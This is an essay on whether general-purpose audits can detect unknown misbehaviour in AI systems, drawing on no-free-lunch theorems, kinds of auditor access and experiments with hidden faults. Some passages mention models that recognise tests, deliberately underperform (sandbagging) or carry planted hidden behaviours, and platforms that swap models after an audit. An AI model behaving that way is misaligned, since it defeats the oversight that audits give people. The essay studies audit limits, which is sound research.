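# Whether general-purpose audits can find unknown misbehaviour in AI systems

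## What a search for unknown misbehaviour has to achieve

An AI audit checks whether an AI system behaves as it should, by examining the system or the process that produced it. Most audits start from a list of requirements. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, describe auditing as evaluating a system's properties, often against criteria fixed beforehand, and compare it with the American car industry, where federal agencies test vehicles against safety and emissions standards. Unlike an emissions tester, the auditor of a large AI system often does not know what to measure, because developers train such systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour, and training can produce behaviour that nobody intended or thought to check for.

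Two kinds of evidence bear on whether a single method, built without knowing what is wrong, could find such misbehaviour across many different systems. Mathematicians have proved "no-free-lunch" theorems, under which all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Experimenters have trained language models to have a secret fault and then tested whether auditors could find it. To compare the two, we have to define what a failure is, what the auditor can observe and what counts as success. Here, an "auditor" is any procedure, human or automated, that examines a system and judges whether it misbehaves.

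### Systems, failures and access

The usual model of an AI system is a function f, which takes an input x from a set X of possible inputs and returns an output f(x). Srivastava (2026) models AI systems this way in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, and Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) used the same model for ordinary software in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*. They add a specification S, the set of allowed input-output pairs. The system fails at x if S covers x and the pair (x, f(x)) is not in S. The failure set F is the set of inputs at which the system fails, and it is empty if the system is faultless. If S does not cover an input, nothing the system does there counts as misbehaviour, so gaps in the specification can make F smaller.

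This description can also cover a chatbot that remembers the conversation, or an agent that works with software tools for hours, if a whole session from a standard starting state counts as one input. Frankl and colleagues take this approach and admit that it is somewhat artificial. Language models also usually pick their words partly at random, so f(x) has to be a probability distribution over replies, and x is a failure point if the probability of a bad reply exceeds some threshold. Counting whole sessions as inputs makes X enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10^47 possible sequences of ten words, and most conversations are much longer than that.

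An auditor's access determines what they can observe. With black-box access, as Cen and Alur define it, the auditor chooses inputs and observes the outputs "but nothing further". White-box access adds the system's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), activations (the values it computes on the way to an output) and gradients (how the output would shift under small changes). In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that white-box access lets an auditor mount stronger attacks and interpret the model more thoroughly. They also describe "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data and the developer's own findings, which helps an auditor target the tests. Their position can be compatible with that of *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which defends black-box access as the least an auditor should have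 because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared several levels of access to a model, starting with the output alone, then adding the raw scores behind it, then the internal layers one by one. They trained small neural networks as auditors at each level and found that the value of access depended on the task. More queries and a larger auditor mattered more than deeper access when estimating how unequally a classifier treats two groups. Access was decisive for catching a developer who reports the response to a different input from the one the auditor sent.

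Having a model's weights doesn't mean understanding them. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) count a system as a black box if its workings are unknown or too complex to reason about. Engineers can prove properties of small neural networks from their weights, but networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large for that.

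Cen and Alur claim that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is true of each tested input if the system f does not change, but the tested inputs may not resemble those that arrive later. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain almost no snow, and whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip. Snow may then act as a trigger, meaning an input or feature of inputs that switches on a rare behaviour. The problem is worse with a language model that can recognise a test, because the signs of testing are themselves part of the input.

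### Four different tasks

"Finding misbehaviour" can mean at least four things, which engineers who test aircraft and autonomous vehicles distinguish. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on such testing by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers most of them as separate topics with their own algorithms.

*Falsification* is the search for one input in F. Success is easy to demonstrate, because the auditor can show the input and the bad output.

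*Certification* is a proof that F is empty. Corso and colleagues call this formal verification and leave it out of their survey. It has to consider every possible execution, so it often fails to scale to large systems. Testing is not a substitute, because only exhaustive testing can prove that a program has no faults, as Bertolino and Strigini state in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*.

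*Estimation* means trying to predict how often the system will fail in use, written P(x ∈ F), where x is drawn from the distribution of inputs in real operation. The auditor therefore needs a model of what users will send, which falsification does not require.

*Monitoring* is the detection of a failure as it happens. *Automata based validation techniques* defines the software version, runtime verification, as checking a current execution against the specification. A monitor has to judge only the case in front of it, but it cannot choose that case and has little time. Some requirements are hard to monitor, and *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, discusses in detail which ones. A distinction in Corso and colleagues' survey shows why. One observed collision refutes "a collision never occurs", but no finite period of watching can refute "the system eventually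 replies".

Suppose a bank's chat assistant has exactly one fault, which is that it states false terms whenever a customer mentions the code of one discontinued account. One conversation in 100,000 contains that code. An auditor who draws 300 conversations at random from real traffic has about a 0.3 percent chance of finding the fault, so random sampling is nearly useless for falsification. It is quite good for estimation, though, because 300 clean conversations make a failure rate above 1 percent implausible, and the true rate is far lower. Another auditor sends 2,000 messages, one for each account code in the bank's history, and is certain to find the fault. But one failure in 2,000 tests is fifty times the real rate, and the auditor could not tell this from the test record. Neither auditor has certified anything, since a fault with a different trigger could have escaped both. A program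 that compares every reply with the bank's current terms would catch the fault the first time it occurred, but it would give the bank no warning before launch.

Frankl and colleagues studied this conflict in general form. They distinguish debug testing, which probes wherever the tester suspects bugs, from operational testing, which samples inputs as users would send them. They assume that developers repair every failure the tests expose, and ask how reliable the program is afterwards. For some programs, the technique that is best at finding failures does not leave the program most reliable, because it finds trivial faults that users would rarely have met. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of F unexplored.

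One method can sometimes do several of these tasks. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) presents a method that is designed to estimate the probability of failure and, in doing so, also finds individual failures and the most likely one. It does not provide certification, but an audit can be worth doing without it. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), a statement of aims by an organisation that audits AI systems, argues that finding some of the flaws already lowers risk. It also names false confidence as a danger. Treating a search that found nothing as certification creates that false confidence.

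### From one named fault to "anything wrong"

Auditors must assume more about the fault with some methods than with others. The fairness audit in Goyal and colleagues' study is highly problem-specific. It measures only the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, and the auditor knows before starting which outputs to compare.

Tools for auditing language models fall along the rest of the scale. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes two of them: Bloom, which examines particular misaligned behaviours (those at odds with what the developers intended) in depth, and Petri, in which one language model invents scenarios and converses with another to test hypotheses that researchers supply. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of language models with hidden behaviours, is further along the scale. In one of its prompts, the auditing model learns that the developers have implanted a specific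 misaligned behaviour and has to work out which. The auditor knows that there is a fault, but not what kind. The instruction to look for anything wrong, in a system that may have nothing wrong with it, is at the far end. A method is problem-agnostic to the extent that it works without assuming which kind of misbehaviour is present.

Even a search for unknown misbehaviour needs some standard of what counts as wrong. Software testers call such a standard an oracle, and Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, regard the lack of good oracles as a bottleneck that better ways of generating test inputs have not removed. In ordinary software, the closest equivalent to looking for "anything wrong" is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of inputs and watches for failures. Fuzzing needs no specification, but *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle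 Prediction* (2026) points out that it detects only crashes, hangs and alarms from memory-checking tools, so a program that computes the wrong answer without triggering any of these can pass. In *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation* (2023), a study of tests for Java programs, the crude standard of watching for unexpected errors was still enough to detect over half of the bugs, both the real ones and those the researchers had injected.

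When a language model recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, it does not crash, and its reply is as fluent as a correct one. Recognising the failure requires a standard for judging what the reply says, such as a pharmacology reference, a rule against harming users or a doctor's judgement. People may also disagree about the standard. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a software system has one true oracle (a standard for deciding whether its behaviour is correct), because different engineers and users may have different oracles.

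A problem-agnostic auditor can know a lot about how to recognise a failure and nothing about where to look for one. For example, it may recognise a harmful reply when it reads one but have no idea which of the 10^47 messages would produce it.

### False alarms

A fair measure of an auditor has to count false alarms as well as misses, because an auditor that flags every system misses nothing but is worthless. Barr and colleagues define an oracle as sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An oracle that accepts nothing, like an auditor that flags every system, is therefore sound.

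False alarms matter most when real faults are rare. If 10 of 1,010 systems misbehave, an auditor that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 1,000 raises 59 flags, 50 of which are false. Its recall, the share of real faults it catches, is 90 percent, but its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is about 15 percent. *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation* recommends that researchers always report both, because somebody has to investigate every false flag.

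Experiments do not always measure both detection and false accusations. The auditor learns from the *AuditBench* prompt that a fault exists, so the exercise tests whether the auditor can find it, but not how often the auditor would report a fault in a model that has none. The grader must reject general observations and accept only a description that captures the core of the planted behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an experiment on models that deliberately underperform, tested for false accusations directly by including three benign models that looked suspicious. One of them, Baobab, overused double negatives and kept repeating the options of multiple-choice questions, but did not underperform on purpose.

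The number of false alarms an audit can tolerate depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test and liken the starting hypothesis to a legal presumption. If auditors presume a system is compliant until they find enough evidence against it, they will wrongly flag fewer compliant systems but miss more non-compliant ones.

### Three ways to score an auditor

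Suppose a system accepts only four inputs, a, b, c and d, and fails on exactly one of them. There are then four possible systems, one for each input that could trigger the failure. The auditor may run a single test and reports a fault only after observing it, which rules out false alarms.

An auditor's score can be its average success over all four systems, counted equally, its success on the system where it does worst, or its average success weighted by a prior. A prior is the set of weights, adding up to one, that an auditor gives to the possible systems or failures before testing. Here the prior is 70 percent for a fault at a, perhaps because similar systems have failed there before, and 10 percent for each of the others.

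| Auditor's choice of test | Average over all systems | Worst case | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 25% | 0% | 70% |
| Always b | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| One of the four at random | 25% | 25% | 25% |

On the plain average, all three auditors find the fault 25 percent of the time, and no choice of test could do better. In the worst case, the random auditor does best. Under the prior, the auditor that always tests a finds the fault 70 percent of the time, seven times as often as the one that always tests b. The 25 percent limit on the plain average can be proved, but the proof gives no reason to doubt the 70 percent figure. That figure does depend on the prior. If the fault is at d, the auditor that relied on past experience finds nothing.

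A limit on auditors' average performance also limits what they can guarantee in the worst case, because a worst case can never be better than an average. This holds whichever prior is used to compute the average. Srivastava's proofs use this fact to bound the worst-case error of black-box evaluators. He chooses at random between a safe model and an unsafe one, then calculates how badly any evaluator must do on average. A limit on worst-case performance, however, doesn't imply the same limit on average performance. For every auditor there may be some system that defeats it, but that system may be one that nobody will ever build.

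A single average also does not show how much results vary. Frankl and colleagues say it can be reasonable to prefer a testing method with a lower average if its results vary less from one application to the next. A regulator who has to rely on one audit of one system might well prefer such a method.

The plain average also uses a prior, one that gives every possible system the same weight. The no-free-lunch theorems are about this average.

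## The averaging argument: over all possible systems, every auditor does equally well

The original no-free-lunch theorem concerns algorithms that learn from example inputs with their correct outputs, then predict the outputs for other inputs. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, judged these algorithms by their off-training-set error, the share of wrong predictions on inputs outside the examples. He proved that, loosely speaking, for any two algorithms A and B, there are as many targets (the true functions the algorithms try to learn) on which A has the lower expected error as there are on which B does.

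When the only outputs are yes and no, exactly half of all the functions that fit a given set of examples give yes at any new input, and half give no. If every function counts equally, a prediction is right half the time, whatever rule produced it. Wolpert illustrates this with cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the algorithm that did best on examples held back from training. Averaged over all target functions, it does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the algorithm that did worst.

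An auditor who tests some inputs and infers how the system behaves on the rest is a learner whose target is the function that marks each input as a pass or a fail. Wolpert proved in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that reasoning alone cannot justify expecting a method that fits its examples to do well on other inputs. Anyone who relies on such a method is implicitly assuming something about the physical world.

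Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, extended the argument from learning to search. A search algorithm picks inputs one at a time, sees the value at each, and can use everything it has seen so far to pick the next one. Let d be a sequence of m observed values, and let f range over all functions from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of values. For any two algorithms a and b,

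Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where each sum runs over every f. In other words, if all functions are equally likely, the probability of seeing any particular sequence of results is the same for both algorithms.

If a system has three inputs, each of which passes or fails, there are eight possible systems. One auditor always tests the first input and then the second. Another tests the first input, then the second if the first failed or the third if it passed. Across the eight systems, each auditor sees "fail, fail", "fail, pass", "pass, fail" and "pass, pass" twice each, so any score computed from these results has the same average for both.

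Some consequences sound absurd. Hill climbing looks for the highest value by moving to whichever neighbouring point is higher. Averaged over all functions, it finds the maximum no faster than an algorithm that always moves downhill, and neither is faster than picking points at random.

### Which classes of problems produce a tie

The average over all functions includes many systems that nobody would build, so a natural reply is to leave those out. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley (2001) worked out which functions can be left out with all algorithms still performing equally well on average. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) states their result that all algorithms have the same average performance over a class of equally likely functions if and only if the class is closed under permutation, meaning that relabelling the inputs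 of any function in the class always gives another function in the class.

The four systems from the previous section, each of which fails on exactly one of the inputs a, b, c and d, form a closed class. Adding a faultless system keeps it closed. Adding a system that fails on both a and b to the original four makes the class no longer closed, because swapping the labels b and c would give a system that fails on a and c, which is not in the class. Auditors no longer all do equally well on these five systems. An auditor with a single test finds a fault in two of them by testing a, but in only one by testing c.

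Igel and Toussaint then dropped the requirement that all functions be equally likely. Auditors still tie if and only if functions with the same histogram, meaning the same number of inputs for each output value, have the same probability. For pass-fail audits, systems with the same number of failures must be equally likely. The tie can therefore hold even if an auditor believes that most systems have no failures, a few have ten and hardly any have a thousand. Knowing how many failures to expect doesn't help an auditor choose tests if they know nothing about where the failures are.

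### From search to auditing

Suppose a system has N possible inputs and fails on k of them, and every placement of the k failures is equally likely. The class of such systems is closed under permutation, because relabelling the inputs moves the failures without changing their number. The auditor runs m tests, each on a different input.

The first test is clean with probability (N − k)/N. If it is clean, the k failures are equally likely to be anywhere among the N − 1 remaining inputs. The second test is therefore clean with probability (N − k − 1)/(N − 1), whichever input the auditor picks. Multiplying m such factors gives the probability that every test is clean. The auditor finds at least one failure with probability

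1 − C(N − k, m) / C(N, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Suppose there are N = 1,000,000 possible inputs, k = 10 of them cause failures, and the auditor tests m = 10,000. The auditor tests 1 percent of the inputs, so it misses each failure with probability 0.99. It misses all ten with probability of about 0.99^10, or 90.4 percent, and so finds at least one about 9.6 percent of the time. The auditor needs about 67,000 tests for an even chance of finding a failure, and about 259,000, over a quarter of all inputs, for a 95 percent chance. Igel and Toussaint give the average number of tests up to the first failure as (N + 1)/(k + 1), or about 90,909 here.

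An adaptive auditor, who chooses each test based on earlier results, does no better. Until the first failure, every result is a pass, so the auditor's plan up to that point is just a list of inputs. Every list of 10,000 different inputs has the same 9.6 percent chance of containing a failure. An auditor who chooses inputs at random is picking one of these lists at random, and so has the same chance. Finding one failure doesn't help to find the other nine, since they are equally likely to be anywhere among the untested inputs.

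*Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function* (English, 2000) proves a similar result for the whole record of observed values. An algorithm has to choose an input before it reads the value there. If the values at different inputs are independent and follow the same distribution, the values already read carry no information about the next one, so the order in which the algorithm reads them cannot change the distribution of results.

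*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes an auditor who trains a model on the results so far to predict how well the system will score on untested inputs. The auditor uses these predictions to decide where to sample, looking for a subgroup on which the system does poorly. This can give the auditor an advantage over random sampling if similar inputs tend to fail together. If all placements of the failures are equally likely, the predictions are worthless and the auditor does no better than by sampling at random.

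The tie applies to the evidence auditors collect, not to how they use it. An auditor who sees a failure and ignores it does worse than one who reports it. But two auditors who use the same rule to turn results into verdicts will have the same average detection and false-alarm rates, no matter how they choose their tests.

### When half of all inputs fail

Wolpert and Macready's original theorem averages over all functions, without fixing k. When the only outputs are pass and fail, this amounts to tossing a fair coin for each input. Failures are then easy to find. The first takes two tests to find on average, and the chance that ten tests in a row all pass is 1 in 1,024.

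With a million inputs, almost all systems in this average have between 498,000 and 502,000 failures. Systems with exactly ten failures have a combined weight of less than one in 10^300,000. The original theorem therefore includes systems with rare faults, but they make practically no difference to the average.

Clean tests, however, give no information about the next input. Even after 999,999 of a million inputs have passed, the last one still fails with probability one half. In nearly all functions, good values are so common and so evenly spread that random sampling finds one quickly, but no algorithm of modest length can predict the values it has not yet read. English's title refers to this contrast. The hardest functions to search are the "needle in a haystack" functions, which have a good value at only one input. An algorithm must check half the inputs on average to find it.

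The literal average therefore describes systems that fail half the time, so it is a poor model of auditing a chatbot that fails once in 100,000 conversations. The version with a fixed small k is much closer to what auditors face, because failures are rare and hard to find.

In that version, clean tests do provide some information. Suppose an auditor thinks a system is equally likely to be faultless or to have ten failures placed at random among a million inputs. After 10,000 clean tests, the probability that it is faultless rises from 50 to 52.5 percent, and after 259,000 it is about 95 percent. Testing is therefore useful, but every auditor still does equally well, because the reassurance depends on how many inputs are tested and not on which ones.

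The theorem rules out the claim that an auditor can choose tests better than random sampling without assuming anything about where the failures lie. An auditor could still find failures, and could still beat random sampling on the systems that developers actually build. Wolpert and Macready call it certain that no practitioner faces a class of problems with a flat prior. But they add that the existence of structure is no reason to prefer one algorithm to another unless someone knows what the structure is and chooses the algorithm to fit it. They base this on further theorems in which the algorithms also tie when the average runs over all possible priors instead of all functions.

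They also describe performance geometrically. Each algorithm corresponds to a list of its success probabilities, one for each possible function, and the prior is a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the algorithm's expected performance. The algorithm does well if it has high entries where the prior has high weights, even if only by luck. Under the flat prior, every algorithm gets the same total.

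### What the tie depends on

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed theorems of this kind and found that some rely on implicit assumptions that limit where they apply. The averaging argument's assumptions are mostly explicit, but real audits often violate them.

The argument assumes equal weights, at least among systems with the same number of failures. Igel and Toussaint (2001) proved in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* that classes closed under permutation are a negligible share of all possible classes. With four inputs that pass or fail, there are 65,535 non-empty classes of systems. A closed class is determined by which numbers of failures it allows, from zero to four, so only 31 are closed.

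This count is weak evidence about real audits because it weights every class of systems equally, just as the original theorem weights every system equally. Igel and Toussaint (2004) themselves ask whether the few closed classes might be the ones that matter in practice. Their better argument is that real problems usually have some notion of neighbouring inputs, and constraints based on it tend to break closure.

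Breaking the tie between auditors may also make very little difference. In the example with a million inputs, suppose failures are 10 percent more likely in one half of the inputs than in the other, and the auditor knows which half. Spending all 10,000 tests there raises the chance of finding a failure only from 9.6 to about 10 percent. In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) asks a related question, namely when the theorem's average stops reflecting the results actually reported in benchmarking.

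The argument also assumes that only untested inputs count, which for search means that the auditor never repeats a test. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (Marshall and Hinton, 2009) shows that methods that repeat tests do worse than methods that do not. In the running example the loss is small. An auditor who draws 10,000 inputs at random and sometimes repeats one finds a failure 9.52 percent of the time, compared with 9.56 percent without repeats. The loss is much larger if the auditor keeps returning to a few favourite prompts.

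For learning, the restriction to untested inputs matters more. Wolpert's error measure ignores every input the learner has already seen, but users often send requests that the auditor has tested. If 1,000 common requests make up 60 percent of a service's traffic and the auditor has tested all of them, the auditor knows how the system handles that 60 percent without assuming anything about the other inputs, provided the system answers the same way each time.

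Wolpert's result also depends on how one scores predictions. It holds for a score that counts each prediction as either right or wrong. In a working paper on the same theorem, Wolpert notes that algorithms do differ under quadratic loss, which penalises the square of the error. Suppose the outputs are yes or no, coded as 1 and 0. Under the flat average, predicting 1 or 0 has an expected penalty of one half, while predicting 0.5 always has a penalty of one quarter. So an auditor who has to state the probability that the next input fails does best by answering 0.5, which is uninformative.

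Wolpert and Macready measure effort by the number of tests and exclude measures such as running time from their results. This is a serious omission for AI audits, because one test may be a single question and another a whole agent session. Two auditors with the same budget in money or computing time could therefore run very different numbers of tests, and the one that ran more would find more failures even under the flat prior.

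Finally, the theorem assumes that the auditor has no information besides the test results. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound search methods because these evaluate partial solutions and so use the problem's internal structure. White-box auditors also use internal structure when they read a model's weights or activations. An auditor who has read the training data, or who knows that the developer's previous model had a particular fault, has side information too. The theorem doesn't cover any of these auditors, though their extra information doesn't guarantee an advantage.

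These limits apply only partly to a system that changes during the audit. Wolpert and Macready prove a second theorem for functions that change between tests. It shows that all algorithms do equally well after the first test if all possible patterns of change are equally likely. When the auditor knows the pattern, some algorithms can do better than others. Suppose all the values move one place along a row of inputs after every test. An auditor who also moves one place along keeps seeing the same value, while one who stays on the same input sees a new value each time.

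### Failing somewhere is different from tying

People use "no free lunch" both for the claim that all methods perform equally well on average and for the claim that every method fails somewhere. Belot's *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) separates the two. Belot calls results such as Wolpert's measure-relative, because averaging over possible situations requires assigning weights to them. Absolute results, which need no weights, show that every method fails in some situations, including some where a rival succeeds.

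In Belot's simplest case, a predictor sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and guesses each digit before it appears. The predictor succeeds if every guess from some point onwards is right. Any given method fails on the sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the method guesses. Every method also has what Belot calls an evil twin, which succeeds only on sequences where the original fails. One such twin is the method that always makes the opposite guess.

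Each method also fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on. If a method guesses every digit correctly from some point on, then the method and the digits before that point determine the rest of the sequence. All the possible finite openings can go on one numbered list, so all the sequences on which the method succeeds can too. No numbered list can hold every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, so the sequences on which the method fails can't all be listed.

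Neither kind of result implies the other. In the four-input example, every auditor who always tests the same input fails on some system, yet these auditors do not tie under the prior. If they have four tests each, they tie at 100 percent and none of them fails on any system. When an audit cannot cover every input, it is easy to construct a system on which the auditor fails. An auditor who follows a fixed rule tests a particular list of inputs on a faultless system, and will miss a fault in a system that differs from the faultless one only outside that list.

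*Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) studies audits of how a model's benchmark score changes as the model gives more answers to each question. It proves that no such audit is best for every benchmark. An auditor can guess in advance which answers are correct and then check the guess with only about log(2/δ)/ε labelled answers, where ε is the error the auditor will accept and δ is the chance of exceeding it. No single audit can use so few labels for every possible table of right and wrong answers, and the saving comes from a good guess about the system.

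### When the audited model can fit any data

The closest published counterpart for AI audits is a theorem by Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* In it, a regulator audits an online platform for demographic parity, measured as the difference between the rates at which a classifier gives positive decisions to members of one group and to everyone else.

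The platform declares what type of model it uses, such as decision trees. The auditor, who knows which group each person belongs to, then queries the model and records the answers. After the audit, the platform can replace the model with another of the same type. The new model must give the recorded answers to the auditor's queries, because otherwise the auditor could expose the switch by repeating them. The auditor wants a guarantee that no permitted replacement would change the parity gap by much. Godinot and colleagues therefore measure the auditor's uncertainty as the largest difference in parity between any two models of the declared type that match the recorded answers.

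They prove that if the declared type can fit any data, this uncertainty is exactly 2 minus the sum of the shares of the two groups that the auditor has tested. The proof compares two extreme replacement models that both give the recorded answers on the tested inputs. On all other inputs, one accepts every member of the first group and rejects everyone else, while the other does the reverse. Both models exist because any pattern of answers is possible, and no other pair could differ by more. The difference depends only on the share of each group left untested, so an auditor who tests 10 percent of each group has an uncertainty of 1.8, out of a maximum of 2, whether they chose those people with a sophisticated adaptive strategy or at random.

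The theorem holds for every model the platform might show the auditor, not just on average over systems, so in Belot's terms it is closer to an absolute result. It applies even to an auditor who knows exactly which misbehaviour to look for. As in Wolpert's argument, when every function is possible, answers on tested inputs do not constrain answers on the others. Godinot and colleagues point out that an auditor who doesn't know what type of model the platform uses is in the same position as one who faces a type that can fit anything.

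But the guarantee is demanding because the auditor has to allow for a platform that swaps models after the audit. Measuring the gap in a fixed model is much easier. A random sample of 1,000 people from each group gives the gap to within about 4.5 percentage points, 95 times out of 100, no matter how complicated the model is.

Godinot and colleagues analysed "dictionary" models, which cannot fit everything because they store answers for a limited number of inputs and give 0 for the rest. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and a dictionary that could store 500 answers, even the best choice of 300 tests barely brought the uncertainty down to 1. When the dictionary could store answers for more than 70 percent of the inputs, the best strategy for choosing 100 tests did no better than random sampling.

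They also extended the argument to models that can fit any reasonably small set of answers and still predict well elsewhere, a pattern called benign overfitting that researchers have observed in large models. They conclude that auditors cannot examine today's large models more efficiently than by random sampling. This goes somewhat further than the proof, which sets a lower limit on the uncertainty for every strategy but does not show that all strategies do equally well.

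Godinot and colleagues trained linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and gradient-boosted trees (which combine many small trees), using 500 settings in all. They used three datasets, which covered 395 students, 6,172 criminal defendants, and 22,268 adults with their incomes. They measured each model type's capacity by how well it could fit random labels, and its manipulability by the uncertainty that remained after a random audit of 10 percent of the data. Manipulability rose with capacity on all three datasets. On the student and income data, the highest-capacity models came close to the maximum uncertainty of 2. On the defendants' data, the effect was weaker, and no model had a capacity above 0.2 on a scale that runs to 1.

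The models that predicted best on new data were mostly not the ones with the highest capacity. On the two larger datasets they had relatively low capacity, and Godinot and colleagues describe the models an honest platform would choose as already easy to audit. A dishonest platform could choose settings that made its model much harder to audit, and in most cases this lowered its accuracy by less than 1 percent. How hard these audits were therefore depended on which models a platform had reason to choose, as well as on what its type of model could represent.

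## Whether trained systems resemble the average case

The flat average gives every possible function the same weight, but developers do not choose their systems at random. They train them on text, images or records of past decisions, which are full of patterns. These patterns help an auditor only if they extend to the inputs on which a system fails.

### Why most functions have no pattern

Suppose a system accepts a million possible inputs, and an auditor writes down 0 for each pass and 1 for each failure. There are 2^1,000,000 possible lists. The Kolmogorov complexity of a list is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it, in some fixed programming language. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares a list of a million 1s, which takes only a few words to describe completely, with the results of a million coin tosses,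 which would probably take about a million binary digits (bits) to describe.

Nearly all lists are patternless, like the coin tosses. Fewer than 2^999,901 programs have 999,900 bits or fewer, and each prints at most one list. So fewer than one list in 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29, has a description at least 100 bits shorter than the list. The flat average is therefore almost entirely an average over patternless lists.

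A real AI system with many possible inputs cannot have a patternless pass-fail list. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits. If the auditor can write the specification as a program too, a short extra program can produce the whole list by running the model on every input and checking the output. The list can therefore be compressed to little more than the combined size of the model and the specification. A patternless list over the 10^47 possible ten-word messages would need about 10^47 bits, far more than any computer could hold.

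Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether the labels in real datasets are patternless by using trained networks to compress them. If a network gives the correct label a probability p, a standard code can store that label in about log₂(1/p) bits. For example, 10,000 yes-or-no labels normally take 10,000 bits, but if a network gives every correct label a probability of 90 percent, they take about 1,520 bits plus the space for the network. Patternless labels would allow almost no saving. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of two standard image collections and of most of the data tables they tried, so they could reject, with extremely high confidence, the idea that these labels were drawn at random from all possible labellings.

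Ordinary trained systems differ from the average case partly because their training data are structured. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, a design meant for images, can also fit images with random labels. On those images it learns a function as patternless as the labels.

### The preference for simple functions

Lattimore and Hutter replace the flat average with a universal prior, which roughly halves a function's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. A function with a 20-bit description gets about 1,000 times the weight of one with a 30-bit description. This prior favours functions with a pattern, without favouring any particular sort of pattern. If the sky has been blue for 1,000 years, the flat average makes green as likely as blue tomorrow, while the universal prior gives more weight to "always blue" than to "blue until today, then green".

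Lattimore and Hutter prove that under this prior some learner does better than chance on inputs it has not seen, so learners no longer all perform equally well. But the proof depends on a single function, which gives the same answer for every input and keeps a fixed share of the prior's weight however many inputs there are. They call the result "extremely weak".

A stronger guarantee holds for a learner that always picks the simplest function consistent with its examples. Suppose a small random fraction θ of n inputs serve as examples, and the shortest description of the true function is K bits long. Ignoring some constants, the learner errs on at most about a fraction 2K/(nθ) of the other inputs. With a million inputs, 10,000 examples and a 500-bit function, that is 10 percent.

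This may be a good result for a learner, but it is of little use to an auditor looking for ten failures in a million inputs. An auditor who predicts that every input will pass is wrong on only 0.001 percent of them, but finds none of the failures. The guarantee would have to be 10,000 times tighter to be informative about faults this rare. It also concerns predicting labels, and Lattimore and Hutter remark that search, where the algorithm chooses what to look at next, is more complex. The method also cannot be run exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every function.

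The choice of examples matters even under the universal prior. In one illustration, the inputs are the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings, all labelled 0, concludes that the label is always 0 and is wrong on the other eight. If the examples were chosen by coin tosses, the learner would very probably find the right rule. An auditor who tests only one region of the inputs can make the same mistake.

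Goldblum and colleagues looked for a preference for simplicity in neural networks. They turned tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images in which each pixel stood for one column, and trained small convolutional networks on them. The networks predicted well although the images had no spatial structure to exploit. A mathematical bound on their error, based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed, came close to their actual error.

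They also measured the probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, gave to number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence grew longer, and the largest version of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more than much smaller versions did. The researchers then used copies of GPT-2, an earlier model, to generate sequences of ten symbols, each one of two possible symbols. Even untrained copies, with random weights, produced simple repeating sequences exponentially more often than complex ones, and this tendency was stronger in trained copies.

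Later work mostly supports the finding, with qualifications. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that random settings of a network's weights produce some functions orders of magnitude more often than others, and favour simple ones. This preference depends on the network's design. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions networks that favour complex functions because their designers changed the formula each unit applies to its inputs. In *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), transformers, the type of network behind most language models, were trained on inputs with random errors. They tended to learn a function that scored best on the noisy data but differed from the true one. A preference for simplicity can therefore cause failures as well as prevent them.

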